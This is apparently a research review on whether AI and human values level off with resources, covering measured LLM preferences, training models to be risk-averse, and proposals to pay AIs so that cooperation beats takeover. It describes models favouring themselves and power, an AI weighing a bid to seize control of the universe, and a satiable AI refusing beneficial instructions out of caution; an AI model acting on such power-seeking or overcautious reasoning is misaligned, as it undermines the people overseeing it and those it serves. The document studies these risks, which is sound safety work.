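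The choices show which kinds of lives a model favours. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated one Japanese life as worth roughly ten American ones, which its developers presumably did not intend. Later training can change such preferences. When the researchers trained a Llama model to match the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly, it went from matching 73 percent of the assembly's majority choices to matching 91 percent.

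Caviola and colleagues asked people about creating ever larger happy populations, but no study cited here tested models on this question. A model could place a logarithmic value on saving existing lives and value creating new ones quite differently.

### Resources for the model itself

Users' requests limit the resources a model wants if it wants them only to carry out those requests, but might not if it wants them for itself. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o put more weight on its own well-being than on that of a middle-class American. They also scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion, while the larger models tended to avoid power that relied on physical force. These results don't show how much power would be enough for a model.

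It is also unclear what counts as the model itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 72 experiments in which eight models strongly favoured themselves over others. When the researchers gave a model a false identity, it favoured that identity instead of its true one. An answer that looks selfish may therefore depend on the identity the prompt gives the model.

A measured preference also does not necessarily motivate a model to act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ranked seven models' preferences over outcomes such as saving lives in particular countries. The rankings predicted 94 percent of the choices set aside for testing. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome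 if the work won.

AI judges that were not told which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome in 51.2 percent of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since the judges preferred their work 77 percent of the time when the prompt simply stressed how important it was to do well. A person who cared greatly about an outcome would usually put in some extra effort for it, although people also sometimes fail to work for things they say they want.

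One possible explanation is that the models treated the sponsor's promise as irrelevant to the task. The experiment offered benefits to people or animals, or changes in policy, but never money or computing power for the model, so it can't rule out that a model would work harder for its own gain.

A model that answers one set of questions coherently may not answer another set coherently. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that models' judgements about flights, apartments and hotel rooms do not fit any single set of dollar values. Studies also differ in what they ask about. Ren and colleagues used models' reports after conversations instead of their choices between imagined outcomes, according to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence on pleasure and pain in models. Larger models again gave more coherent answers, but how a model rates a creative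 conversation against a hostile one does not show how many resources it wants.

### Training a model to have enough

Developers need not accept whatever preferences emerge from text and ratings. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to give four models a strong preference for modest, reliable gains, in the hope that an AI with that preference would accept payment for cooperating instead of gambling on seizing far more. They wrote principles such as "I am content with enough" and specified the utility curve

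u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is the change in the model's resources in dollars. This curve starts at −1 and approaches a ceiling of zero very quickly. A gain of $500 provides more than 99 percent of all the value that further money could bring. A 10 percent chance of winning any fortune, however large, is worth less than $11.

Although the principle describes satiation and the formula only a ceiling, the two would rarely lead to different choices in practice, because the value of another dollar soon becomes negligible.

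To train each model, the researchers put the principles in the prompt of a copy of it. They then adjusted the model until its answers resembled the copy's, without the principles in its own prompt. Then they tested it on imaginary bets. In one, the model has $70,000 in its own bank account and must choose between an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000. If the chosen bet fails, it loses the $70,000. The formula ranks the first bet higher, although the second has a far higher average payout.

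Two of Google's Gemma models learned to choose almost as cautiously as the copies that could see the principles. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models improved much less on the standard bets. The Gemma models' caution also carried over strongly to bets over hours of computing time, and more weakly to bets over lives saved. Statements about what the model is like, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than step-by-step decision rules.

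Dhoot and colleagues compared this approach with training models directly on examples of such bets. The models trained on examples often failed when the format changed. When asked to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a list, they often put all of it on the gamble. The models that had learned from principles also made mistakes, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious when the best choice was only slightly better than the alternatives.

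The training changed some attitudes the researchers had not targeted. All four models became more inclined to prefer an immediate reward to a later one. However, their answers to a separate set of questions about acquiring wealth changed little. A model can therefore become much more cautious when gambling for resources without any clear change in its stated desire for them.

Most studies of models' preferences use sums that would hardly affect a household. Dhoot and colleagues included bets at stakes they call astronomical, and they cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which models that had learned caution from small bets partly kept it at such stakes. These bets were hypothetical, as was Bain and Bongiorno's $100 billion lottery. None of these studies gave a model control over resources close to the size of an economy, so they don't test whether a model with that much would stop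 acquiring more.

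## Whether values learned from humans would be bounded in resources

AI systems may one day control far more resources than any person ever has. If they learn their values from people, they could learn that some amount is enough, or that more is always worth having. The evidence on human wants comes from people of ordinary wealth, so researchers have to extrapolate from it, and they disagree about how.

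### Satiable and linear values

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) calls values "resource-satiable" if a very rich society could almost fully satisfy them with a small share of its resources. One of its examples is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive. That would have cost at least twice the world's output in 2017, but it would take only 5 percent of output in an economy 50 to 75 times as large.

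With a linear value, twice the resources can achieve twice as much good. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible to exist has a linear value if each extra person takes about the same amount of resources to support.

Gambles can help distinguish linear values from satiable ones. Suppose a woman could stake everything she has on an even chance of doubling it. If her value is linear, the possible gain equals the possible loss, and she would accept if the prize were slightly more than double. If her value is satiable and already at 90 percent of its maximum, she would refuse, because winning could add at most 10 percentage points and losing would take away 90. Bostrom and colleagues apply a similar test to power. They think most people would much rather be sure of power over one life, their own, than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of power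 over none.

Refusing to stake everything on a chance to double it doesn't prove that a person's value has a ceiling, since she would make the same choice if the value of each additional unit fell fast enough. Raising the prize is a better test. If she has 100 units and her value follows the logarithm of one plus what she has, she would refuse to stake them on an even chance of 10,000 units but would accept for 10,300. If her value has a ceiling and she is already at 90 percent of it, she would refuse at even odds however large the prize.

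### Extending the happiness line

In the phone data that Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed, median happiness was about five points higher, out of 100, at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000, or about 1.2 points per doubling of income. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that spacecraft from Earth could eventually reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars. If a person's resources grew 10^20-fold, they would double about 66 times, and this trend would predict a gain of about 82 points, compared with about 74 points for 10^18-fold growth.

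The line must flatten at some income beyond the data, because most people would eventually reach the top of the answer scale. The data don't show whether this happens at $1 million a year or at the output of a galaxy, or whether the feeling itself has a limit or only the scale does.

For gambles on this scale, even a logarithm that never levels off is much closer to a ceiling than to a linear value, so where the line bends matters less than one might expect. Suppose a woman values only happiness, hers is 70, and it would fall to zero if she lost everything. If the line continued to 152, she should stake everything on a 10^20-fold gain whenever her chance of success was above 46 percent. If happiness stopped at 100, she should require more than 70 percent. With a linear value, she should accept any chance better than one in 10^20.

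### Personal wants and moral aims

People value things other than their own happiness, and their desire for resources to pursue those things may never level off. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the long-term effects of AI, considers what would happen if everyone became millions of times richer. If the value of each extra dollar falls more slowly when spent on a moral aim than when spent on oneself, people would eventually put nearly all their additional money toward the moral aim, even if they care about it only weakly.

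Even very weak concern for others can be enough to make someone give. The woman in the earlier example, who weighted a dollar for others at a millionth of a dollar for herself, started giving once she was spending $500 million a year on herself. With a weight of a trillionth, she would start at $5 trillion a year. No one has that income today, but dividing 10^20 stars equally among eight billion people would give each of them more than 12 billion stars. She could keep her $5 trillion a year and hardly reduce what was left for everyone else.

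The opposing view is that people will remain mostly self-interested however rich they become. People in rich countries have many times the income of their ancestors, yet they still spend most of it on themselves, their families and their friends. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a return of 5 percent, that would bring in $800 billion a year, but they give away only around $50 billion, or 6 percent of that return. The share people give today also correlates very little with how rich they are.

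Self-interested wants need not be bounded either. Forethought points out that someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. Two rivals might each want to build more galaxy-sized works of art than the other. These wants could absorb any amount of resources without helping anyone else.

The treatment of animals is a hard case for the first view. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about what shoppers want and slightly about animals. At low incomes she allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. Once the society is rich enough, she discourages it, however little she cares about animals. So far growth has had the opposite effect. Forethought notes that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and by 2025 killed over 70 billion land animals a year. Bostrom and colleagues could reply that the world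 is not yet rich enough, or that good meat substitutes will remove the conflict. Either reply could be right, but present behaviour gives little support to the idea that wealth alone makes people generous.

The figures on billionaires' giving are weaker evidence than they seem. Billionaires mostly keep what they don't give away rather than consume it, so giving little does not show that they still have many wants of their own. They might also have a weak but linear concern for others that would not be visible in their giving at today's levels of wealth.

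Both views imply that people's total demand for resources would keep growing. Forethought concludes that, if people decide deliberately how to use the resources of the universe, most will go to whichever aims lose value most slowly, whether those are moral, selfish or ideological. The two camps disagree about which kind of aim that will be. The answer matters greatly for what the future is like, but much less for whether people would ever stop wanting more.

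### Whether one good society is nearly enough

A third position is that a good society of modest size would contain most of the value the future could have. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of this kind. In it, a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or, if they choose, beyond it. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little.

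One test is a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia, confined to our solar system, and a gamble with a 0.001 percent chance of the best achievable future and human extinction otherwise. Someone whose values are linear in resources should take the gamble, because the best future might fill 10^22 solar systems. Most people would think that reckless, and would probably still refuse if the best future were even larger. Their refusal is some of the most direct support for the idea that human values have a ceiling and that one good society comes close to it.

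MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most plausible moral views, including those with a ceiling, are harder to satisfy than this suggests. They call a future "mostly great" if getting it for certain is better than a 50-50 gamble between the best achievable future and extinction. They then ask under which views with a ceiling a wide range of good futures would be mostly great.

Some people might put the ceiling on the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably so large that it contains a vast number of other civilisations, in which case humanity can change its total value only slightly, and a short stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight. Suppose value follows the curve 1 − 1/c, which has a ceiling of 1, where c is the number of units of good things in the universe. If c is already a million, adding 20 units is worth 1.99998 times as much as adding 10. In practice, someone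 with this view would treat the value of humanity's resources as linear.

Others might put the ceiling only on the difference humanity makes. The result then depends on how they combine good and bad things. One way is to give each a separate score that levels off, then subtract the bad from the good. If one happy solar system gets at least halfway to the ceiling for good things, and bad things count equally, then one miserable solar system gets at least halfway to the ceiling for bad things. A civilisation spread over 10^22 stars could be perfect everywhere else and still lose half of the possible value because of suffering around a single star.

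The other way is to subtract the bad from the good first and apply the curve to the result. A small amount of suffering then hardly matters, so many futures count as mostly great. But Forethought finds a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, that future would be worth no more than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly great.

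Only the first of these arguments implies that values with a ceiling would still create a practically endless demand for resources. If good and bad things count separately, people would soon have all the happy worlds they wanted, and the difficulty would be preventing suffering. They might still want control of every reachable star to make sure nobody suffers there.

The argument about the size of the universe also assumes that people care about its total value. Someone who thinks one good society is enough has probably never thought about distant aliens, and need not change her mind on hearing that they exist. Forethought objects on theoretical grounds to caring only about the difference humanity makes. However, an AI that learned from ordinary people's judgements would learn the views they hold, even if those views are hard to defend.

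MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt the intuition that a common-sense utopia would have almost all the value possible. People often expect one attainable improvement to give them almost everything they want, then notice what is still missing once they have it. Easterlin made a similar argument about consumer goods. Value may also depend on several factors multiplied together, such as happiness, freedom and variety. If there were five factors and a society scored 80 percent on each, it would have only 33 percent of the possible value. More resources would not necessarily help, since a society can be very rich and still not be free.

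### What an AI might learn from

Whether an AI's learned values would have a ceiling depends partly on which evidence about people it learned them from. Suppose an AI manages the affairs of a woman who has $10 million, and someone offers her $100 billion with no conditions. The table shows what the AI might conclude from each of four kinds of evidence.

| Learned from | Relevant evidence about people | Likely decision |
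|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The very rich keep most of their fortunes and often go on adding to them | Accept |
| Stated wants | In most of the 33 countries in the lottery survey, the majority chose $10 million or less | Decline |
| Felt well-being | Happiness rises by about 1.2 points per doubling of income, with few data above $500,000 | Accept, for a gain of up to about 16 points |
| Reflective judgement | Careful thought makes people somewhat more sensitive to large numbers | Probably accept, and use most of it for others |

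The 16-point estimate assumes that happiness rises with wealth as it does with income, and that the line continues far beyond the data. If the line flattens soon after $500,000, the gain could be close to zero, but the AI would still have no reason to decline unless the money made the woman less happy.

Each kind of evidence can also mislead in a different way when resources are vast. An AI that copied people's behaviour would copy their status contests and the habits they wish they could break. One that learned from stated wants would rely on answers people gave with nothing at stake, about sums they can hardly imagine.

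Felt well-being and satisfied wants usually go together today, because money, health and education tend to improve both. Forethought expects them to diverge once technology lets people design new kinds of minds. An AI that valued only pleasant feelings might fill the universe with machines that feel bliss but have no friends, knowledge or plans. One that valued only the satisfaction of wants could meet its aim by changing the wants themselves. Forethought warns that future people could engineer themselves and their children to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. In that case wants would be satiable at any level of resources, because their designers could decide how much was enough.

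Reflective judgement may be the least predictable guide to what people value. Forethought argues that people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways could reach very different conclusions without making any factual mistake. It also suspects that reflection aided by very capable AI would make people more likely to adopt linear values that give the far future full weight. An AI trained on people's first reactions might therefore learn that value levels off, while one trained to predict what the same people would think after years of reflection might learn that it doesn't. Many people might also refuse to act on the views they would reach after reflection, which could seem alien to them now.

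### Mixtures of satiable and linear values

An AI might well learn a mixture, since most people seem to have one. Suppose the total value it assigns to a future is

(1 − e^(−s)) + 0.000001 × n

where s is the number of stars devoted to a satiable aim, such as a comfortable life for everyone on Earth, and n is the number devoted to a linear one. The first star adds 0.63 if it goes to the satiable aim and a millionth if it goes to the linear one, so at first the linear aim seems negligible. But after about 14 stars, another star is worth more to the linear aim. If the AI had 10^20 stars, it would use 14 for the first aim and all the rest for the second.

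The linear part would also determine which risks the AI took. With 14 stars, the AI would already have almost all the value the satiable aim could provide. Yet it would gamble all 14 on any chance better than one in a hundred trillion of getting 10^20 stars, because the linear aim could then add a hundred trillion units of value. So a mixture of satiable and linear values acts much like a purely linear value once the satiable part is nearly satisfied.

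This result depends on how the parts are scaled, and under some scalings the views with a ceiling keep most of their influence. Forethought considers someone who is equally unsure between three moral views, one linear and two with a ceiling. If each view rates extinction at 0 and the best achievable future at 1, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on the other two. The average is 0.53, so this person would give up common-sense utopia for a gamble between extinction and the best future only if the chance of the best future were above 53 percent.

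Around the 1920s, however, astronomers began to realise that the universe humanity could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who scaled her views this way would have had to cut the weight of each happy life on the linear view to less than a billionth of its previous value. Forethought considers this absurd, and thinks that fairer ways of scaling give the linear view more weight. Training an AI would have to settle how it scales these views, perhaps without its developers ever noticing.

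### Sharing resources

Diminishing returns make it easier for people or AI systems with different aims to share. Eric Drexler illustrates this in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* with two parties who each hold half of the world's resources just before new technology increases the total a thousandfold. If value is logarithmic in resources, an equal split gives each party about 10 doublings of its resources, while taking 90 percent would give one party 10.8. If a party that fights for 90 percent and loses is left with what it has now, it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 92 percent. If value is linear, the threshold is about 56 percent.

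Drexler adds that how people value a windfall depends on how much they have when they consider it. Someone earning $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling that income than about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million a year, although the two doublings are worth the same under logarithmic utility. This makes agreement easier before the windfall arrives. Afterwards the second $100 million might start to matter, which is a reason to settle the division early and make the agreement hard to break. Drexler also accepts that the desire for status limits how far goals can align, and that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

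Satiable and linear values are especially easy to combine. Forethought suggests that people content with a common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way, and people who want as much total happiness as possible could have every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get nearly all they wanted. Two groups with different linear values would have much less to gain from a deal, because every galaxy one group used would be lost to the other. Bostrom and colleagues argue that in a very rich world, whether the powerful are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. A tiny share of resources could satisfy many values that now go unmet because they cost too much.

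### AI systems designed to gain little from more

Developers could deliberately try to give AI systems sharply diminishing returns to resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes this as a safeguard in case an AI ends up with goals its developers did not intend. Suppose such an AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of seizing control of the universe. If it values resources linearly, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation more attractive. The paper's main example of steeply diminishing returns is the curve that Dhoot and colleagues used. With that curve, an offer of $394, or about 10 cents a day spread over time, would be enough even if the AI thought there was only a 51 percent chance that people would pay as promised. The curve need not be so extreme, because an AI whose value curve levelled off ten thousand times more slowly would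 still settle for about $3.9 million.

The calculation works only while the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover, so it would not restrain a system almost certain to win. Forethought hopes, though, that weaker systems could be paid to help make later ones safe. Developers can also afford to train AI systems only on small bets. The caution that models learn from these carries over only partly to astronomical bets, a problem that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* examines in Qwen3-8B.

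An AI might also reject such values on reflection, since preferring a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe seems silly. Forethought agrees that the preference seems unwise, but finds no inconsistency that would push the AI to change. A more practical worry is that an AI that cared only about human welfare, and whose value levelled off this quickly, might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because it slightly raised the risk of a terrible future. Forethought therefore advises against combining this curve with the goal of maximising welfare.

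Alex Mallen makes a related proposal in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. If an AI picks up an unintended want that takes few resources to satisfy, its developers could satisfy it, which might free the AI to focus on safety work that is hard for people to check. Mallen would still prefer to prevent unintended wants.

An AI whose wants had a ceiling would still take any extra resources it could get without giving anything up or taking a risk. It might also want more as protection. An AI that only wanted to keep one garden alive forever could always use another wall, water supply or guard.
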